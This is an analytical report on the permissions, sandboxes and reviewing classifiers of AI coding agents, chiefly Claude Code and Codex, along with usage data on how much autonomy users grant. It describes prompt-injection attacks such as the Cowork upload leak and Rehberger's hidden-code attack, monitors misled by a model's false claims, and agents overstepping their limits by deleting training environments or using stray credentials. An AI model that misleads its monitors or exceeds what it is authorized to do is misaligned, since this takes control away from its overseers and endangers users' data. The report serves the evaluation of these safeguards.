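According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code allows some of the agent's actions without sending them to a second model, called the classifier. These include actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the developer can review later. Claude Code also follows the user's own permission rules, but suspends rules so broad that they would allow any code to run. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

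The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking. If it decides to block, it evaluates the action again with written reasoning, and the second decision replaces the first. It receives the user's messages and the actions Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations or anything Claude has read. Claude therefore can't talk it into approving an action, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach it directly. By contrast, Mythos 5's written claim that everything was simulated misled the monitor that Anthropic tested on the July incidents.

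When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the user. Anthropic says auto mode has stopped some serious mistakes by its own employees' agents. In one case, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand machine environments and delete others that were running training jobs.

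The second decision makes the classifier block fewer harmless actions, but also makes it less safe. In Anthropic's tests before the launch, the quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, in which Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user has authorized. With the second decision added, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of overeager ones. Anthropic knowingly accepted this tradeoff. It argues that auto mode should be compared with having no checks, and says it is arguably a step backward for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

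In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user might ask Claude to tidy up a proposed code change, and Claude might do so by overwriting the project's shared history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorize it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

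### How many harmful actions get through

Anthropic repeated the 0.4% and 17% figures in May. In August it reported that auto mode had blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with human testers and missed about 11%. It also published results from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions.

| Test of the classifier | Actions it should have blocked | Share it missed |
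|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions, March 2026 | 52 real ones from Anthropic employees' sessions | 17% |
| Data theft, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Planted commands, August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, August 2026 | Artificial attacks in real coding sessions | 12%, then 7% after Anthropic improved the classifier |

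The 17% and 11% miss rates in the table come from different tests, so they don't show that the classifier improved. The March test used actions that Claude had really attempted, often with some apparent permission from the user. The planted commands in the August test were chosen to be obviously dangerous, so they may have been easier to catch. The 17% is also imprecise because it represents about nine misses out of 52. If those 52 actions are a fair sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Apollo's results are better evidence of improvement, because Apollo retested the classifier partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

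Even the lower rate adds up over a long job. Suppose an agent attempts five overeager actions and the classifier has the same independent chance of missing each one. With a 17% miss rate, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 61%. With an 11% miss rate, it is 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44%. Real misses probably aren't independent, because a classifier that has misread the user's consent once may misread it again in the same session. That would make sessions with no misses and sessions with several misses both more likely than if misses were independent.

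The human testers did much worse than the classifier. Given five dangerous commands, they would almost certainly let at least one through at their rate. Asking them to check the classifier's work would hardly have helped, since they caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users choose their own mode and may choose it according to the task.

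These results support replacing approvals that people barely read with auto mode, but Anthropic has also made auto mode the default for people who do read them. The change began on 14 August for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, except where users or administrators had set another default. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the normal starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, on every plan. Users can switch back, and administrators can disable it. Anthropic warns in the documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

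The new default is strong evidence that Anthropic wants Claude to act with less human involvement. One of Anthropic's stated reasons was to let Claude work unattended for longer, and it reported that auto mode's users on its team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more code changes for review. The default is weaker evidence that Anthropic is widening Claude's access, because auto mode doesn't open any file or network address that a user couldn't already have approved, and it restricts what Claude can do for users who had turned the checks off.

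### Outside tests and criticism

Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test agents against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. In a real setting, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it ran in Codex with OpenAI's reviewing model. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the gap may have changed.

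The perfect score is little evidence of how well auto mode works, because the latest Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks even with permission checks off and no additional safeguards. The attacks had also been optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who adapted to the newer models might do better, as attackers did against Opus 4.7 when they could make 100 attempts. Trajectory Labs tested the agents with its own browser connection, so the results don't cover the browser tools that either developer sells.

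Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He worries about attacks that look like ordinary work. For example, the setup instructions for a software package might tell the agent to install a second, malicious package, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could recognize this. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

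Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported such an attack. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes how he got Claude Code to run harmful code hidden among downloaded files. Rehberger claims the attack works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode's classifier, which had let the program start, blocked the command to stop it as dangerous.

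Willison first described this as a failure to resist prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that Claude had never followed instructions planted by the attacker. The attack therefore doesn't contradict Trajectory Labs' result, but it shows how much that result leaves out. Rehberger concluded that unattended agents need a sandbox with restricted network access and no passwords inside, and Willison agrees.

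### When data leaves by a permitted route

In the February exercise, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. All 25 used the same prompt, so the result measures how reliably that prompt worked, not how easily attackers can fool Anthropic's employees. Anthropic thinks a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. When the researcher later shared the prompt in the company's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read the chat. Staff added a distinctive marker to the conversation so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

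In May, Anthropic said that only limits on file and network access could have stopped this theft, but in August it added a rule to auto mode that might also help. The classifier is now designed never to approve sending secrets or private code to an outside party, even when the user asks for it. Anthropic didn't say whether this rule would stop the February prompt. The rule works only if the classifier recognizes the theft, and it applies only in auto mode.

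The Cowork leak, in which a planted file made Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account, exposed a different weakness. The file included an access key for that account, and Cowork's network filter checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. A filter that checks only the destination also can't distinguish a download from an upload, which is why Anthropic came to see each allowlist entry as granting a capability. Claude Code's sandbox filter has the same limitation because it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, and Anthropic warns that allowing a broad site such as GitHub can let data leak out. A user who approves GitHub to fetch one file may also have approved publishing to it, possibly permanently.

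Anthropic fixed the Cowork leak by adding a filter inside the virtual machine. The filter passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry that session's own credential, so it rejects an attacker's key even though the destination is permitted. Anthropic couldn't make this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks like one from any other program. The fix covers only one address, and any other service on the allowlist that accepts uploads would need its own rule.

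### What moved outside Cowork's virtual machine

Anthropic later moved two parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine, one of which was the harness. In the first version, any failure while the virtual machine was starting made Cowork unusable. With the harness on the user's computer, Claude can still respond and help find the fault. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because code that Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine, under the same file and network limits. That seems fair for the code, but the move weakens an advantage Anthropic had seen in the original design, where no process outside the virtual machine could grant exceptions. Users now have to trust that the harness won't grant any.

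The other part was the local connectors, programs on the user's computer that link Claude to other software. Inside the virtual machine, they were difficult to inspect and could break when the machine was updated. Some couldn't work there at all because they had to communicate with a database or another program on the computer itself. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

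Moving the connectors widened access more than moving the harness did. A connector to a local database gives Claude a route to that database that the virtual machine doesn't control, so how much damage Claude could do depends on what the user has installed. A user who installs no local connectors is no more exposed than before. Anthropic moved the connectors deliberately, to improve reliability and to support connectors that the sealed design had ruled out.

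Anthropic also lets Claude operate programs through the screen, a feature it calls computer use. In April 2026, *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, by thezvi, listed it among the new features of Claude Code on Apple computers and of Cowork on Windows. In Claude Code, Claude works on the user's real desktop, outside the sandbox, and the user approves each application separately. Approving an application is much like adding an address to an allowlist. A user who lets Claude open an email program to find one message has also given it a way to send mail.

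## What OpenAI's Codex may do by default, and how users lift the limits

Codex runs every command in a sandbox from the start, while Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it aims for "conservative defaults for the sandbox that still enable meaningful work". By default, commands can change files in the project folder and read most files on the machine, but they can't use the network.

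### What each default allows and costs

Codex can edit code in the project folder without asking about every change. Some folders inside the project stay read-only, including those that hold Codex's own settings and the records and automatic scripts of Git, a program that tracks versions of code. Otherwise an agent could loosen its own limits or plant a script for Git to run later. OpenAI admits that an agent could still tamper with other software in the project, and that the developer's usual list of changes might not show it.

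Codex leaves most of the machine readable so that build tools work, and this includes files that contain access keys. Blocking the network reduces the danger, because a command that reads a key can't upload it. If a user opens the network to download a package, a command could also upload any key it can read.

Willison (2025) found that the command-line version of Codex already used a macOS sandbox feature when it came out in April 2025. That November, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reported that commands could write only to folders the user had approved and had no outgoing network access by default. A year later, OpenAI described the same two limits, although its models had become much more capable by then.

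### Why commands stay on the user's machine

OpenAI uses the isolation features of macOS, Linux and Windows to restrict Codex's commands in the environment where the user already works. It chose this over running them in a container or virtual machine, away from the user's other files, because developers' laptops are personal setups that are hard to copy.

The tools that Willison released in the same week instead run the agent's commands in a separate Linux system, so a password stored outside the chosen folders isn't there to read. The drawback is that the project's own tools have to work in that system too. Willison calls his tools prototypes.

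OpenAI also sells a version of Codex that runs in containers on its own servers and can't reach the user's computer. According to OpenAI, a setup phase can go online to install the packages the user has specified before the agent starts work. The agent then doesn't need its own connection to get them. OpenAI therefore knows how to separate the agent's work from the user's machine, and runs the local version on that machine for convenience.

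### Ways to widen access

Codex has separate controls for what its commands can reach (the sandbox) and for when it must ask the user for approval. Under the usual policy, it works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it. Users can widen its access in several ways.

| Method | What it permits | How long it lasts | Available since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a request | One action outside the sandbox | That action only | Launch in April 2025 |
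| Approving a type of action | Similar actions | The current session | May 2026 or earlier |
| Command rule | Every command that starts with the chosen words | Until someone removes the rule | April 2026 or earlier |
| Permission profile | Access to the files and sites it names | As long as the profile is in use | About April 2026 |
| Auto-review | Requests that a reviewing model approves | One request at a time | April 2026 |
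| Full access | Anything the user's account can do | As long as the mode is on | Early versions |

A command rule can allow far more than the user who wrote it expects. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed all commands beginning with "python". Because Python is a general programming language, this rule lets Codex run almost any program outside the sandbox. One person had permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the limits off. Customers probably write similar rules, since people at OpenAI do.

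Permission profiles are more precise. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes them as named policies that set which files commands can read or change and which sites they can contact. A profile can also narrow the default, for example by hiding the files where a project keeps its access keys. But it can't start from the full-access profile, so a user can't remove every limit and then add a few back.

OpenAI labels profiles a beta feature. Daniel Vaughan, who blogs about Codex, described an early form of them in *Codex CLI Approval Framework* on 8 April 2026. Later that month, Vaughan (2026) explained in *Codex CLI Split Permissions* why the three older modes were too coarse for teams. A team might want the agent to write to a shared cache, stay out of files containing secrets and contact only one site, but no mode offered that combination.

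Full access removes the approval prompts as well as the sandbox. OpenAI has offered it since early versions of Codex, but the settings for its own staff, which it published in May, don't allow it (OpenAI, 2026). Employees can't override those settings, which also restrict web searches to OpenAI's stored copies of pages. An individual customer can turn on full access without anyone else's agreement.

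### A model that answers the requests

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, the model that answers Codex's approval requests in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox doesn't change. That is accurate, but Trębacz and colleagues also write that Auto-review "expands what Codex can do without human intervention". They report that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

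A user can approve a type of action for a whole session, but the reviewing model judges each request separately. If the model refuses a request, the user can overrule it for one retry of that exact action, though the model reviews the retry too and may refuse again. Codex stops what it was doing after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

Unlike Claude Code's classifier, Codex's reviewing model sees some of what the agent has read. This gives it more context but presumably also exposes it to instructions hidden in web pages. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, though Trębacz and colleagues don't explain how. They also warn that Auto-review isn't a defense against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

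In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers only attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers it to 90.2%, although Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses weren't serious. Anthropic reported 83% for its own classifier on overeager actions, but it tested real actions, so comparing that figure with Auto-review's 90.3% doesn't show which reviewer is safer.

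In OpenAI's measurements, Auto-review approved about 99% of requests that users had already approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but can't show that those requests were safe.

Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI should aim for agents that people can trust with "the same level of permissions as employees", which they say isn't possible yet. A footnote adds that this "far future" may come "as soon as late-2026". This is direct evidence that OpenAI wants agents to have wider access eventually, but the sandbox defaults it described in November 2026 hadn't widened their access.

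### What changed in 2026

OpenAI's documentation lists the user as the default reviewer, so Auto-review has to be turned on. Anthropic, by contrast, made auto mode the default in August. OpenAI did make Auto-review easier to turn on. It used to require three matching settings, and a user who missed one got ordinary approval prompts. Vaughan (2026) reported in August, in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*, that a single option was now enough.

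Another change that month made the sandbox stricter. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, version 0.150.0 made Codex on Linux and Windows block access, instead of allowing it, when the sandbox can't enforce a rule that forbids access to a particular file or folder. The new default protects users who don't know that their rule has failed.

OpenAI also removed an option called "full-auto", which turned off approval prompts but kept the sandbox. Users can still choose that combination through other settings, so the removal restricts them less than it might seem. Vaughan's two posts from August differ on which version finally removed the option.

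In its dated changes to Codex, OpenAI kept the main limits on file writes and network access and closed a gap in how the sandbox handles failures, but it also made it easier to run Codex without a person approving requests. Users can tighten or loosen these limits with profiles. Anthropic's switch to auto mode is stronger evidence of a developer pushing its users toward less supervision, because it changed the default.

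Auto-review adds a check for users who would otherwise have chosen full access, but it removes human review for users who would have kept answering approval prompts. OpenAI's published figures don't show how many users are in each group, so it's unclear from them whether Auto-review makes users safer overall.

### GitLab runs the job even if the sandbox fails

GitLab, a platform where companies store, test and release software, also lets agents work automatically. Its sandbox, built with isolation software from Anthropic, limits the files an agent can reach and the sites it can contact. The sandbox needs that software and certain permissions on the machine running the job. If either is missing, GitLab explains, the job runs without the sandbox and the network rules stop applying. The job's log shows a warning, but the job can otherwise run normally.

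Claude Code has the same fallback. It is easier to miss in GitLab, because the jobs run on remote machines and nobody has a reason to read the log when a job succeeds. An administrator might spend days choosing permitted sites, only for the agent to ignore the whole list. That would be a misconfiguration, but GitLab shares the responsibility because it chose what happens when the sandbox can't start.

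GitLab's sandbox became generally available in version 18.8, and version 19.6 added a setting that lets administrators forbid runs without it. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* now states that a job runs without the sandbox "unless the sandbox is required". Individual projects can't override the requirement. But GitLab can't guarantee complete isolation for projects that supply their own software, because it checks for the sandbox by looking for the program that creates it, and those projects also supply that program.

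GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes another control, which handles failure in the opposite way. Administrators can set rules that always allow a tool, always deny it or make the agent ask first. If the service that looks up these rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools. But if nobody has written a rule for a tool, the agent may always use it. By default, GitLab thus prioritizes finishing the job over restricting the agent, and customers have to add restrictions themselves.

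### Microsoft lets developers set the limits and Windows enforce them

Microsoft has built Microsoft Execution Containers, a general sandbox for agents. It appeared as a preview in June 2026, and IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* dates its general release to 7 October. An agent's developer lists the files and network destinations that a task needs, and the operating system enforces the list. The agent can't change its own permissions. For example, an agent that edits a website's code can work on the project without seeing the user's personal documents.

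Developers can choose how strong the separation is. The lightest container restricts a single program. Another gives the agent its own Windows account, desktop and clipboard, so it can operate programs without touching the user's session. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* also lists a small virtual machine, which is still experimental.

Developers can't easily predict what an agent will need, so Microsoft provides three modes for the lightest container. The first blocks every action that isn't on a list of allowed actions, and the second also records what it blocked. The third allows the unlisted actions but records them, so that developers can see what an agent uses before they write stricter rules. A developer who never switched to a blocking mode would ship an agent whose limits this sandbox didn't enforce, though Windows' other protections would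 still apply.

OpenAI's Codex supports Microsoft's containers, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in July that the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, a coding agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, already used the lightest one. In October, GitHub began letting a model answer some of Copilot's permission requests. The model can approve requests that are clearly safe, but everything else goes to the user, who also has to turn the feature on (GitHub, 2026). This is more cautious than OpenAI's Auto-review, which can let a risky action go ahead without a prompt if the reviewing model decides that the user has authorized it.

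Microsoft's tools make agents easier to restrict, but each agent's developer sets the initial limits and may make them generous so that the agent can finish its tasks. At the October release, company administrators couldn't yet restrict these containers independently of the developer, though Clubic reports that Microsoft was preparing to allow this. Codex and GitLab already let administrators set rules that the people below them can't loosen. Someone who runs Codex on a personal laptop has no administrator and can switch from the default to full access without anyone else's approval.

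## How much freedom users and companies give agents, as measured

The settings in Claude Code and Codex determine what users can allow an agent to do. Usage data can show what they actually allow, but each study measures only some aspects of an agent's freedom.

| What people measure | Typical figure | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions granted | Share of sessions with approval prompts turned off | Whether the agent used the permissions |
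| Time unattended | Minutes an agent works before it stops | What the agent could reach during that time |
| Tools available | Downloads of tools that can change things | Whether an agent ever used the tools |
| Work delegated | Share of tasks an agent leads | How much access the work required |

None of these can substitute for another. An agent can work all night in a sealed sandbox without reaching anything valuable, but with an administrator's password it can delete a database in seconds.

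### Anthropic's study of its own users

The most detailed study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers millions of interactions. Some come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The others come from its public API, which customers use to build their own products on Claude. These products are more varied, but Anthropic can't reliably link a customer's requests into sessions, so it studied about a million tool calls individually. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the data and didn't read the conversations.

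Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works unattended by timing each turn, which starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same, so the growth came from a very small share of turns.

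Turn length measures elapsed time, not task difficulty. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and so does a model that splits the job among several copies of itself. A slow computer makes turns longer without giving Claude any more freedom.

### Did users come to trust Claude more?

The figure rose smoothly rather than jumping each time Anthropic released a model, which is evidence that better models were not the only reason for the longer turns. Anthropic suggests several causes, including growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to Claude Code itself. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* presents trust as the explanation, but Anthropic never measured trust directly.

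The smooth rise is also weaker evidence than it seems, because better models alone could have produced a fairly smooth one. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which spreads any jump over a week, and users probably take some time to switch to a new model and learn what it can do.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic offers two possible reasons. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of work, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. But if hobby projects explain part of the fall, they may also explain the last part of the rise, since people might leave an agent alone for longer when mistakes matter less.

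### Approvals and interruptions

More experienced users also gave Claude more freedom. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full auto-approval, never stopping for permission, in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so these users had chosen the setting themselves.

Anthropic describes this as a steady accumulation of trust, but the same pattern would appear if users grew tired of approving prompts. The most experienced users may also have been readier to skip prompts from the start. The figures cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day.

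Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but most sessions by experienced users still had some manual approval. The published averages don't show whether the people who turned off approvals were the ones who interrupted. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input.

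The reasons for the interruptions suggest that users were mostly steering the work. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive" (17%). Users who interrupt for these reasons are paying attention to the result, but they may not notice that an agent has read a file it shouldn't have.

Claude also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 12% of these stops, it asked for missing credentials or other access. An agent can therefore prompt a user to widen its access, although asking is far better than using stray credentials, which Mythos 5 did in Siren.

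In August, Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. It also reported that 5% had a rule allowing any command and 43% had one nearly as broad, like the "python" rules for Codex, but it did not make clear whether these were percentages of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Even if they covered only users who had written a rule, about 24% of active users had removed most of the protection that approval prompts gave them for shell commands.

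Of Claude Code users, 62% had either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Users can still be selective when they have something substantial to judge. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

These numbers don't show whether users granted more freedom between February and the summer, because they measure different things. The February study separates users by experience and counts sessions with full auto-approval, while several of the August figures count anyone who has ever used an option. Sessions without approval prompts are also weaker evidence of what users want since auto mode became the default.

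A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from October 2025 to April 2026, reports that people now use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week. This figure doesn't measure how much freedom they give it, because those hours could consist of many short, closely supervised turns.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic argues that its data points to a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is that Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged both the difficulty of the tasks and whether they had succeeded.

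Anthropic also compares its turn lengths with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. That seems far longer than the 99.9th-percentile turn, which Anthropic puts at about 42 minutes. METR has since found that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

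METR measures how long a task would take a human, while Anthropic measures how long Claude runs. If Claude finishes a five-hour human task in 20 minutes, a 20-minute turn already uses all the ability METR measured. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across the two measures, but it concludes in the main text that they "together" suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The comparison can't support that conclusion. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised on important work.

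Anthropic also sells the agent, so it benefits if customers decide they are supervising Claude too closely. The word "overhang" makes caution sound like waste, and some coverage presented it that way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* said that people weren't using Claude Code's "full potential". Anthropic's main conclusion, however, was that agents need better monitoring after release.

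Anthropic has an interest in the claim that there is an overhang, but the claim could still be true, and the company's internal figures give it some support. But those figures measure whether Claude completes tasks, and an agent can be very good at that while ignoring its limits. Mythos 5 kept up its GitHub campaign for 34 hours, which shows that it could work for a long time without help but is little evidence that it should have been allowed to. A stronger case for an overhang would compare similar tasks done with more and less supervision, and count the harm as well as the successes.

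The study also argues that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action. Such a rule would be expensive for Anthropic, but the company's argument is stronger here because the approval fatigue in its own tests suggests that people wouldn't read everything they approved.

### Risky and irreversible actions

Claude rated the risk and autonomy of the roughly one million tool calls from the public API on a scale from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. Most actions were low-risk. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

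The measured share of calls with human involvement is probably too high, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The measured share was 67% for highly complex tasks, where supervision would be hardest, and 87% for the simplest ones.

The 0.8% figure is the share of actions that were irreversible, not the share of jobs that included one. If an agent edits files 200 times and then emails a customer once, only about 0.5% of its actions are irreversible, but every such job includes an irreversible action. Long programming jobs contribute many calls to the sample, and software engineering made up nearly half of it.

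Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. The riskiest example was building hidden ways to steal access keys, which averaged 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk, and trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic believes many of the thefts were security tests, and it can't tell whether the trades were real. It also can't see whether a customer has a person check an agent's work later. The study can therefore show that high-risk uses were rare in Anthropic's traffic, but not how many of them could have done real damage.

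### Tools that read and tools that act

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A developer packages one or more tools in a program called an MCP server, and any agent that supports the standard can use them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes the protocol's warning that its tools "represent arbitrary code execution and must be treated with appropriate caution". The paper adds that a server on the user's computer runs with the permissions of the user's account.

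Because many of these servers are public, outsiders can count them without a developer's help. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), who works at AISI and Oxford, collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein used Claude to sort them into tools that read data, analyze it, or change something outside the agent. Human checkers agreed with 81% of the labels.

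Tools that act made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. The increase came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. These are hard to govern through permissions because an agent with a browser can do almost anything a website allows, whereas a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk.

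The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Other high-stakes tools were less common and often handled the less serious parts of a job. Medical tools, for example, could process images but not authorize prescriptions.

Stein also provides some evidence about who widens access. Among tools from registered companies, such as PayPal and GitHub, the share of downloads going to tools that act rose from 21% to 71%. Companies publish many of these tools for their own services, so they are deliberately letting agents make changes in those services. In other cases, independent programmers provided access first. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, several months before Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar access into their chat products.

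Agents also increasingly help to build the tools. The share of new servers with clear signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and Claude Code was the most common assistant. Agents therefore help to create new kinds of access, though the data contains no evidence that they decide who gets it.

Downloads measure how often people install a server, not how often agents use it. One agent setup may install the same server many times, while the connectors built into chat products often don't appear in the data. Stein had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers, and had to assume that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. A browser tool counts as one that acts even if the agent only reads web pages with it. The starting point of 27% comes from a period when few people used MCP, with about 80,000 downloads in January 2025 compared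 with 14 million in February 2026. These problems probably don't explain all of the shift toward tools that act, because the shift is so large, but the 65% figure doesn't measure the share of agents' actions that change something.

The counts also don't measure how much autonomy agents have, which Stein notes depends on how people configure them. For example, an agent with a payment tool may need approval for every payment.

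### Inside the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI use agents heavily in their own research, but nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the company used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads", the second-highest level, means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. At the level below that, Claude does large parts of the work under close direction.

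More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, and none was fully autonomous. Ghaffary blurred the levels in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* by writing that Claude also collaborates on about 90% of the work, a figure that already includes the 26% it leads. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, so it may miss work that people didn't write about.

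About 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on the internal platform that Anthropic uses most, though this figure doesn't indicate what each agent could access. A monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked over 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analyzed that month, or about one in 47,000. The number of blocks doesn't measure how often agents overstepped their limits, because it excludes anything the monitor missed and may include harmless actions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. At this scale, people supervise agents mostly by directing their work and handling a few alarms.

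OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long agents run. By mid-August, agents in its research organization were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the tenth who used the most used more than $7,000.

An agent's workday may achieve much more or much less than a person's, so the 3.1 figure doesn't mean that agents did three-quarters of the research. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents produced. The researchers delegated a lot of work, but they still decided what to work on and often corrected the agents' work along the way.

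Both companies have reasons to present their agents as productive, though they also published details that make the agents look less independent. Outsiders can't check either set of figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking additional measures, including how much of a company's research spending goes to capital rather than labor, and whether people can still oversee the research as it speeds up. The oversight measure would be more useful for judging control than another count of agents.

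### Large firms

The main evidence about companies outside the AI industry comes from surveys. McKinsey, a consulting firm, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organization was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%.

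The survey counted people, not firms, so a news report that says "40% of large firms" would misstate the result. The answers are also self-reported. Scaling can also be narrow. Even in IT, where respondents reported it most often, only 12% of the whole sample said their organization was scaling agents. About 31% of respondents at large organizations reported scaling agents that write software, the kind of agent in most of the cases above.

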